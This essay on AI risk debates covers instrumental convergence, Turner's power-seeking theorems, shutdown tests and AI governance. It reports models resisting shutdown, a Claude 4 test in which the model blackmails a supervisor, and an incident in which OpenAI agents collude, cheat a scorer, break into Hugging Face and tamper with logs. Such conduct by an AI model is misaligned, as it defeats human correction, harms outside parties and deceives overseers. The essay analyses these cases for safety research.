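The animals are good evidence that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate, but they don't show that only evolution can. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who was working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking when the article appeared, pointed out in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that even if evolution leads to a survival instinct, a system without an evolutionary history won't necessarily lack one. He did think the article raised a good question about why people, who choose an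 AI's objective, would choose one that rewards seeking power.

AI systems might also start to evolve. If some could copy themselves with small changes, the versions best at spreading would become more common, whatever their designers intended. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think evolvable AI might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. LeCun's argument would not apply to such systems, because they would have the evolutionary history that he says today's systems lack.

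### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means, because those means would raise their chances of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The idea doesn't depend on the agents having instincts. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, put it forward in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. An AI looking for a cancer drug and one trading shares would both do better with more computing power, and neither can achieve anything after someone switches it off.

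When LeCun shared his article on Facebook, Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches off the person. If coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the person has a 1% chance of stopping it, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot's best plan is to press the button, however small the chance of interference. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

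LeCun replied that a simple term in the objective would prevent this. If $p$ is the chance that the person stops the robot and $c$ is the penalty for disabling a person, the robot leaves the person alone whenever

$$1-p > 1-c, \quad\text{that is, whenever } c > p$$

so in the example a penalty of 0.02 is enough. LeCun is right about the example. But the robot could also lock the kitchen door, which is worth 1 and carries no penalty because nobody thought of it. Zador even suggested, as a reason not to worry about killer robots, that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

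LeCun also pointed out that once a robot sent to fetch coffee has delivered it, the robot has no more reason to survive and anyone can turn it off. This is a good reason to give machines tasks that end. However, many jobs companies want done, such as keeping a warehouse stocked, have no end.

LeCun thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms when it misbehaved. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped maximizing time spent in the app. Russell said this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, saying that bad side effects emerge and people correct them. He suggested they both agreed that nobody can predict every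 consequence of an objective, so objectives must be open to change. He thought they disagreed about the risk of inadvertently building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and with an objective people could no longer change.

Instrumental convergence is one reason people might lose the ability to change a machine's objective. A robot that cares only about fetching coffee would fetch less of it if someone changed its objective to tea, so it has the same reason to prevent that change as to prevent a shutdown. Facebook could change its algorithm because the algorithm had no way to resist. LeCun's remedies work as long as the machine doesn't interfere with them, but Russell worries that it will.

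If safeguards failed, LeCun said, machines would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing resources. Zador added that a robot that killed people would risk retaliation. These are good points about a household robot, but software that could copy itself to many computers would be harder to attack. Bengio said that a system trained to judge another's behavior tends to be biased, so the second machine might have faults of its own. He also worried that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

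Finally, LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would seek to dominate. That may be true of orangutans, which can't plan years ahead. But a machine that searches for the best plan pursues a subgoal exactly as far as it helps with the goal, not as a separate drive that could be weak or strong.

### A theorem about optimal agents

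Turner thought both sides had been arguing informally about something that needed a definition. He and several co-authors tried to provide one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, collects the reward attached to each state it visits, and always acts optimally. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 measures its patience. At 0 it cares only about the next state's reward, and close to 1 it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

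Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. The power of a state $s$ is, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent could collect from there, taken over the possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the total reward that the best behavior would earn, with later rewards counting for less. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in will pick the better one, which raises its power to 2/3.

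Their main results concern what optimal agents usually do. Suppose that an agent can either shut down or settle in one of three other states, and that a patient agent goes wherever the reward is highest. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters. With $n$ alternatives to shutdown, the share is

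$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 90% for nine alternatives and 99.9% for 999. The general proof uses swaps. Whenever a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, exchanging the rewards of two states gives one that makes staying on the best choice. Turner and colleagues conclude that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favor staying on. Turner's follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters for the small world in the original paper. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

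The proof has several limits, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of them:

- The agent is optimal and lives in a finite world that it can observe completely. Real systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned behavior.
- The environment has to be symmetrical enough for the swaps to work. Randomness in the world can break the symmetry.
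- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements, each counted equally. Engineers don't pick rewards by shuffling them, and they usually try to specify a good one.
- Having more options isn't always sinister. The same result suggests that a robot will tend to avoid breaking a vase, because it can't unbreak it.
- Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

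### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents reach many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that only a claim as strong as the third would support fears of extinction. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

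Thorstad objects to the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep but never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the same counting most agents should choose to go there. If that is right, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

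The second answer seems right to me about the modeling, because the count depends on how the theorist divides the world into states. But this does little to weaken Russell's robot example. The robot would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because there is no coffee in either. The simple argument requires only a goal that the agent can't achieve once it has stopped.

Thorstad's bank example raises the harder question of whether an AI would have scruples that compete with its goal. He thinks people have exaggerated how badly a capable system would misunderstand its instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give every living person tumors for research, a plan Russell had used as a warning. This is weak evidence about conduct, since the model was only describing what it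 would do. It also may not apply to other kinds of AI, since language models learned from human writing why such a plan is monstrous. LeCun and Sutton expect language models to be replaced by systems that learn mostly from sources other than human writing.

### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some language models avoided being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the fullest version of the study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

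The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task. This fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

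For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, the company's interpretability team, which studies how models reach their answers, read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in the same test. The team concluded that the model resisted because it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. They found that the resistance vanished when the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished in three leading models when the team told them they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model with a survival instinct should have resisted harder after being told that.

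The tests support LeCun's claim that machines have no instinct to survive. They also fit instrumental convergence, because Russell's robot has no such instinct either and resists being switched off only to finish its task. The tests show a narrow form of that thesis, in which a particular instruction gives a model a reason to stay on. They don't show that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves, and Google DeepMind's results are evidence against such a tendency.

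Thorstad thinks the study provides little support for fears of catastrophe because it tested a single task, the task involved no significant harm, and most of the failures came from Grok 4. But Grok 4 stood out only after the researchers added the instruction about shutdown. Without it, the three most capable models behaved in much the same way, and a user could easily forget to mention shutdown. A 2% failure rate would also mean about 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, which hardly matters on a math quiz but would matter a great deal in an emergency shutdown.

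Thorstad also mentions a test in which Claude 4, an Anthropic model, had access to fictional company emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The setting was artificial, but nobody had suggested the threat to the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

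The July 2026 incident caused real damage, though it happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16.

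Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a digest of the report by the company noze, puts the number of messages at more than 70,000 and the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. It reports that the investigators reconstructed the motive as a wish to understand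 how the scorer worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum version of the report, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to join in.

LeCun told Forlini on October 1 that the agents in the incident did as asked, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed." (A sandbox is a closed environment meant to isolate a program from everything else.) He blamed poor human oversight and a lack of understanding of cybersecurity at many AI companies, and called such incidents "totally preventable."

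LeCun's point depends on what the agents had been asked to do. Business Today's *AI safety warning* reports that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their assigned task. If LeCun means that they had been asked to do well on a test and that everything else followed, he is restating instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a wish to dominate. The agents needed information about the scorer to succeed, so they obtained it, along with one another's help and access to systems they had no permission to use.

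He could also be making the more ordinary point that the test rewarded breaking into software, so agents that broke into the wrong software were misapplying the skill being tested. This is a fair reason not to infer too much about agents that do office work. It explains the attempt to tamper with logs less well, since that was aimed at the people running the test.

LeCun's diagnosis also weakens his 2019 argument. He said then that worrying about machines without safeguards was like worrying about cars without brakes, because nobody would be stupid enough to leave the brakes out. In 2026 he says that one of the richest AI companies in the world built horrible safeguards. He may be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack, but his 2019 argument relied on engineers being competent.

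In his favor, people did find out about the attack, and no agent seems to have kept any lasting power, so this was the kind of early failure his comparison with jetliners relies on. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators also calls it a major warning shot but thinks it "might be the last one we get."

The warning is more useful the more investigators can learn from it. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR's team examined were spoofed, so nobody can take the written record at face value. A reader of the forum version criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms on investigators and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR has since called for deeper inquiries into such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including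 whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the misbehavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### How far this applies to other designs

The agents in these tests were all language models with further training, so the experiments are less relevant to the designs of LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever than the coffee argument is.

LeCun's planner resembles Russell's robot more closely than a language model does, because it searches for the actions that best achieve an objective and constantly creates subgoals. Whether it adopts a harmful subgoal depends on whether the guardrails at each level rule it out. The design has two advantages. Each task has a final state, which makes LeCun's reply about the delivered coffee more convincing, and the planner doesn't learn by reinforcement. If METR's inquiry found that reinforcement learning had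 taught OpenAI's agents to target the scorer, LeCun's system would avoid that cause.

The theorem of Turner and colleagues fits Sutton's design best, since it concerns agents that maximize reward over a long future. His agent would keep learning throughout its life, so its task would never be over. It would also start without human text, and so would lack whatever scruples language models learn from it. But Sutton thinks the world is far too big for any agent to learn completely, so his agent would never be optimal in the sense the proof requires. He also expects many agents to compete and cooperate, which gives each a reason not to provoke the others. Zador made the same point about retaliation, but it holds only while no agent is much stronger than the rest.

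Sutskever's suggestion that people avoid building a single-minded reward maximizer resembles Thorstad's point about the bank. An agent that cares about several things is less likely to sacrifice the rest for one of them. But avoiding such a maximizer addresses only the risk that a system will seek power. Sutskever also expects companies to release systems that can learn to master any job, and such a system could gain enormous influence simply by being good at its work. It might accept every shutdown request and still do great harm if its idea of a good outcome were slightly wrong.

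## Whether people should stay in charge, and what should be done now

Even if engineers could build a superintelligence that did what they meant and never sought power, no experiment could settle whether people should keep giving it orders. LeCun assumes they should, since submission to humans is one of the guardrails he would hard-wire. Sutton thinks people who insist on staying in control are claiming more than they are entitled to.

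### What Sutton and Patel disagree about

Sutton told Patel that people should not feel entitled to have things always go well for them just because they were here first. He asked how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future. He would rather people worked on their own goals and families, which they can influence far more than they can influence the universe. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one way, because others will want it to go another way and will fight over it.

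Patel had already objected to the idea that people should feel better about AI if they regard it as kin. Nazis were human too, he said, and nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states anyway. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

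Sutton is right that "humanity losing control" overstates what most people have to lose, since they never had much control. But even people with no say over their government have some protection, because rulers need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A ruler with capable machines might not need them. A citizen of a country occupied in 1940 may have had little influence before the invasion and still lost nearly everything. Sutton's reply also leaves out Patel's point about kinship, that people judge their successors by how they will behave.

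Patel then brought up the Bolshevik Revolution, arguing that a Russian unhappy with the tsar had good reason to want change but should have asked what kind of change before joining the revolution. Sutton agreed that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, before warning against entitlement. So he conceded that a bad present doesn't justify every alternative. But the example also supports his warning, because the Bolsheviks had the attitude he was warning against: they were sure how the whole future should go and forced it on everyone else.

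Patel's last comparison was with raising children. He said it would be wrong for parents to decide that their son will be president and their daughter will run Intel, but they can still teach their children values that will make them behave decently if they become powerful. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can still teach honesty or the habit of refusing harmful requests. Sutton accepted this, and added that change should be voluntary and that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

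Sutton's doubt about universal values is a good argument against fixing one moral code in a single dominant AI, but a weak one against teaching AI to be honest, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that deceives them. Sutton also named a value of his own when he asked that change be voluntary. That request means little if AI systems hold power and don't respect it, so somebody would have to teach them to.

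In an interview for IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he said people should treat AI as children, not as tools or slaves, and guide it until it becomes independent. He said AI could learn compassion, fairness and cooperation as children do, from parents who show those values. He also repeated his 2015 warning about turning AI into an adversary.

The comparison with children breaks down because Byrnes may be right that most people are born wanting to fit in and that machines won't be. A child without that desire could watch compassionate parents for eighteen years and learn how compassionate people behave without becoming compassionate. Parents also give up control slowly, to people of roughly their own ability who will live under the same laws as everyone else.

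### An argument for replacement

Sutton asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used nearly the same words for the standpoint from which one person's good counts no more than another's. The philosopher Derek Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) applies that kind of impartiality to AI. Shiller argues that if people can give future generations a much better world by making a fairly small sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including the capacity for better lives than humans have. He concludes that people should arrange for their own extinction so that the planet's resources can support those beings.

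Unlike Sutton's account of the universe's stages, this argument gives a reason why replacement would be good. It depends on the artificial beings having lives that can go well or badly, and nobody knows how to check that. If people wrongly assumed the machines had such lives, they would have given up everything for beings that feel nothing. The argument also requires the sacrifice to be small, which rules out killing anyone. At most, it could justify people choosing not to have children.

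Bernard Williams had already answered this way of thinking in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who come to Earth and conclude that things would go better without humans. Williams thought the right response would be to ask which side one is on. He believed the universe has no point of view, so human life can matter only from some particular standpoint, and people have only the human one.

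If Williams is right, preferring a human future isn't a mistake about value, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge people entitled. That is a good answer to Sutton, but it doesn't show that people may ignore artificial minds. Williams's question about which side someone is on also has a bad history, since nationalists ask it too. An AI system with a standpoint of its own could ask itself the same question. People and AI systems might then have only strength to settle their disagreements, which is the kind of conflict Sutton hopes to avoid.

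### People who become part AI

Sutskever would like people to stay involved, but doubts that giving each person an AI that does their bidding would work for long. He told Patel that such an AI might earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's interests in politics, and send a short report on what it had done, to which the owner would reply, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever thinks this is precarious because the person no longer takes part. A generous income for everyone might work for a while, he said, but governments and political systems last only so long.

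His answer, which he twice said he doesn't like, is for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", a much more advanced version of the brain implants made by Elon Musk's company. The person would then understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in the AI's situation.

Sutton counts augmented humans among the successors who will take power from people as they are now, whereas Sutskever sees augmentation as the way for people to keep power. Both descriptions could be true of the same event, since those who merged with AI would think they had stayed in charge, while those who refused would find others running the world.

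Sutton's worry that an AI could lose its mind by absorbing what a copy has learned also applies to Sutskever's proposal. A person connected to a far more capable AI would run the same risk and be less able to notice it. If 99% of the thinking behind a decision took place in the machine and the person experienced the conclusion as his own, that feeling would be poor evidence that he had made the decision. Merging preserves control only if the person can reject what the AI concludes, so the AI half needs to be trustworthy first. Sutskever's long-run answer therefore can't replace a solution to alignment.

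### Open models and regulatory capture

LeCun's main political worry is that a few companies will control the AI systems everyone uses. In July 2025, according to Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), he said that the biggest danger was AI mediating every digital interaction, rather than AI behaving badly. He wants many open systems so that people can choose among their biases, as they choose among newspapers. He also said that if a country restricted its research to hold back rivals, they would still get access "just with a delay", and the country would lose the ideas that come back to it from abroad.

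He has since taken part in building such a system. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), a report on his visit to Seoul in October, describes him as chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a large shared model by federated learning. Each country or company trains on its own data and sends only changes to the model, not the data, to a central server.

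Most of these projects concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a company that releases a model this way can no longer monitor its use, withdraw access or change it. The objection is serious because of LeCun's own safety proposal. He counts it as an advantage that engineers can edit a guardrail, but if the whole system were open, anyone who downloaded it, including a criminal, could set the guardrail's weight to zero. His idea of using a second machine to stop a rogue one might help if honest users had more computers and defending were no harder than attacking.

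LeCun thinks Amodei's warnings serve Amodei's interests. In November 2025 Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out almost without human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused such companies of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to their own advantage, by using questionable studies to get rules that would shut out open competitors. A year later he wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2, a 2019 model, to make open models illegal and stay in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic and called it "a new form of medieval obscurantism".

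NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) points out that the Ottoman history is more complicated, since there was Arabic printing in Aleppo in 1706 and the sultan authorized a press in the capital in 1727. It also quotes Amodei as saying in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. That leaves open who decides which capabilities are dangerous, and LeCun has reason to care about the answer even if Amodei is sincere.

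### The proposal to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their most capable models. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs of AI that helps to improve itself. He had not supported the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, because he thought the models then were too weak to be dangerous. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and secure their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

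Amodei wanted these evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states to the extent they could verify compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, he claimed that using an extra year or two well could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

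How much time a slowdown would gain depends on who joins. Suppose the companies that agree to it are $L$ months ahead of the best developer that doesn't, and they cut their speed to a fraction $r$ of what it was. The outsider, still at full speed, catches up after

$$t=\frac{L}{1-r}$$

months. With a lead of eight months and half speed, that takes 16 months. By then the leaders have made the progress they would normally have made in eight, so the slowdown has gained eight months. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up in eight months, and the gain is again eight. The gain is equal to the lead however hard the leaders brake, because afterwards the outsider sets the pace. An extra year or two would therefore need a lead of that length or an agreement that covers nearly everyone who matters. The sum assumes that the outsider's speed doesn't depend on the leaders. An outsider who learns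 mainly by copying them would slow down too.

Open models shorten the lead, since they let everyone start from the same place, so LeCun and Amodei disagree even if nobody bans anything. LeCun objected in Geneva that restrictions only cause a delay, which is what Amodei wants. Whether the delay is worth having depends on whether there is a danger to prepare for, and LeCun clearly rejects Amodei's view of that danger. In the Fortune interview, less than three weeks after the essay, he called Amodei "deluded" and later "crazy" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He also described effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and effort into AI risk, as "super toxic", and blamed its followers inside AI companies for a paranoia that leads to poor decisions.

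Sutskever takes the other side. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Sutskever commented that the power of future AI will require unprecedented measures such as these, but that they will work only if countries adopt them together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

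Part of what Sutskever predicted to Patel has happened. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's essay, and Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes the change partly to incidents with existing models, which is close to Sutskever's point that people have to see powerful AI before they act. There was little cooperation even at the end of November, when OpenAI was still calling for common safety standards.

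Sutton opposes centralized control of AI, though he doesn't seem to have commented on Amodei's essay. In May 2025 he listed letters calling for a pause, attempts to align AI with people's goals, and limits on computing power as examples of "centralized control". According to BetaKit, he found the arguments for controlling AI "eerily similar" to those for controlling people through speech restrictions, tariffs and sanctions, and thought that fear drove both. NUS News reported that a month later, in Singapore, he said many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control, which would stifle cooperation, "the source of all that is good in the world". He prefers what he calls decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

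Sutton's list includes measures that require very different amounts of authority. Limiting computing power requires someone to inspect data centers and punish violations, while a company can train its own model to be honest without anyone's permission. A slowdown falls somewhere between. If rival companies agree to slow down because each expects to be safer, they are pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit, which Sutton's principle seems to allow. He would have more reason to object if governments enforced the agreement on companies that had never joined. But Sutton himself says that people often "suck" at cooperating, and cooperation often depends on some enforcement, as it does with contracts.

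### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published another essay, calling for a speed limit on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the statement that people must remain in control of the future.

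Besides a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. OpenAI has begun to publish its progress in perplexity, the measure it favors for setting thresholds. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

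OpenAI had proposed limits before. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programs should oversee the largest projects. The new limit concerns the distance between AI and people, whatever the speed. OpenAI gave no units, but the idea is roughly

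$$A \le H + G$$

where $A$ is the ability of the strongest AI, $H$ is human ability and $G$ is the gap that society permits. Both $G$ and $H$ can grow, and if people became part AI, as Sutskever suggests, $H$ might grow a great deal. The limit would then depend on whose ability counts. If it followed a few thousand people with the best implants, everyone else could fall as far behind as if there were no limit.

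OpenAI agrees with LeCun that people should stay in charge. Sutton would presumably see OpenAI's proposed limit as centralized control based on fear. LeCun would have a practical objection. His world models predict abstract summaries of what a camera sees, so they have no perplexity on text, and neither would Sutton's agent if it learned without language. A rule based on perplexity might let either of them through while holding back a weaker language model. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

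### Whether interests explain the views

LeCun told Axios in May 2026 that people shouldn't listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). Altman partly conceded the point in July, according to Inc. Russia (2026). He said that much of the fear about AI is justified, but that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control in a few companies.

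The same suspicion applies to LeCun, whose company plans to release open-source code and would suffer from rules against it. Investors have put billions into Sutskever's company, which has "safe" in its name and is worth more if people think superintelligence is near and dangerous. Sutton built his career on reinforcement learning and has a new company based on it.

An interest can make someone's testimony worth less. If $D$ is the claim that the danger is real and $W$ is the event that a particular person warns of it, then

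$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not }D)}$$

Suppose a listener thinks the danger is 10% likely. If an adviser with nothing at stake would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't, the adviser's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. If a chief executive would warn 90% of the time when it is real and 75% when it isn't, the executive's warning should raise the estimate from 10% to only about 12%. At worst, the executive would warn equally often either way, and the warning shouldn't change the estimate at all. Even then, it isn't evidence against the danger, though LeCun sometimes argues as if it were. Reassurance from someone who profits from calm should be discounted in the same way.

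The timing also suggests that the skeptics' interests don't fully explain their views. LeCun argued in 2019 that machines would have no wish to dominate, years before he had a company to protect. His support for open models is harder to separate from his job, because Meta released open models while he worked there. Sutskever signed the statement on extinction a year before he founded SSI, so his fears more likely shaped the company than the other way round. Sutton was giving talks on the singularity in 2013, and he now opposes limits on computing power even though they would hurt his largest competitors far more than his own company, which wants to run an agent on 20 watts.

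LeCun and Sutskever have the most similar stakes of any two skeptics. Each left a large AI company to start a laboratory that sells nothing yet, has raised more than a billion dollars, has Nvidia as an investor, and will succeed only if something better than today's language models comes along. Their stakes therefore don't explain why Sutskever fears superintelligence and LeCun doesn't.

A speaker's interests matter most when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can examine LeCun's argument about evolution or Sutton's four steps without trusting either man. Nobody outside SSI can judge Sutskever's ideas about generalization, and Anthropic's account of a cyberattack depends partly on records that only Anthropic holds. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check some of these claims, whatever the company's interests. LeCun could support giving evaluators that access, which is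 part of Amodei's plan, without believing anything else Amodei says.
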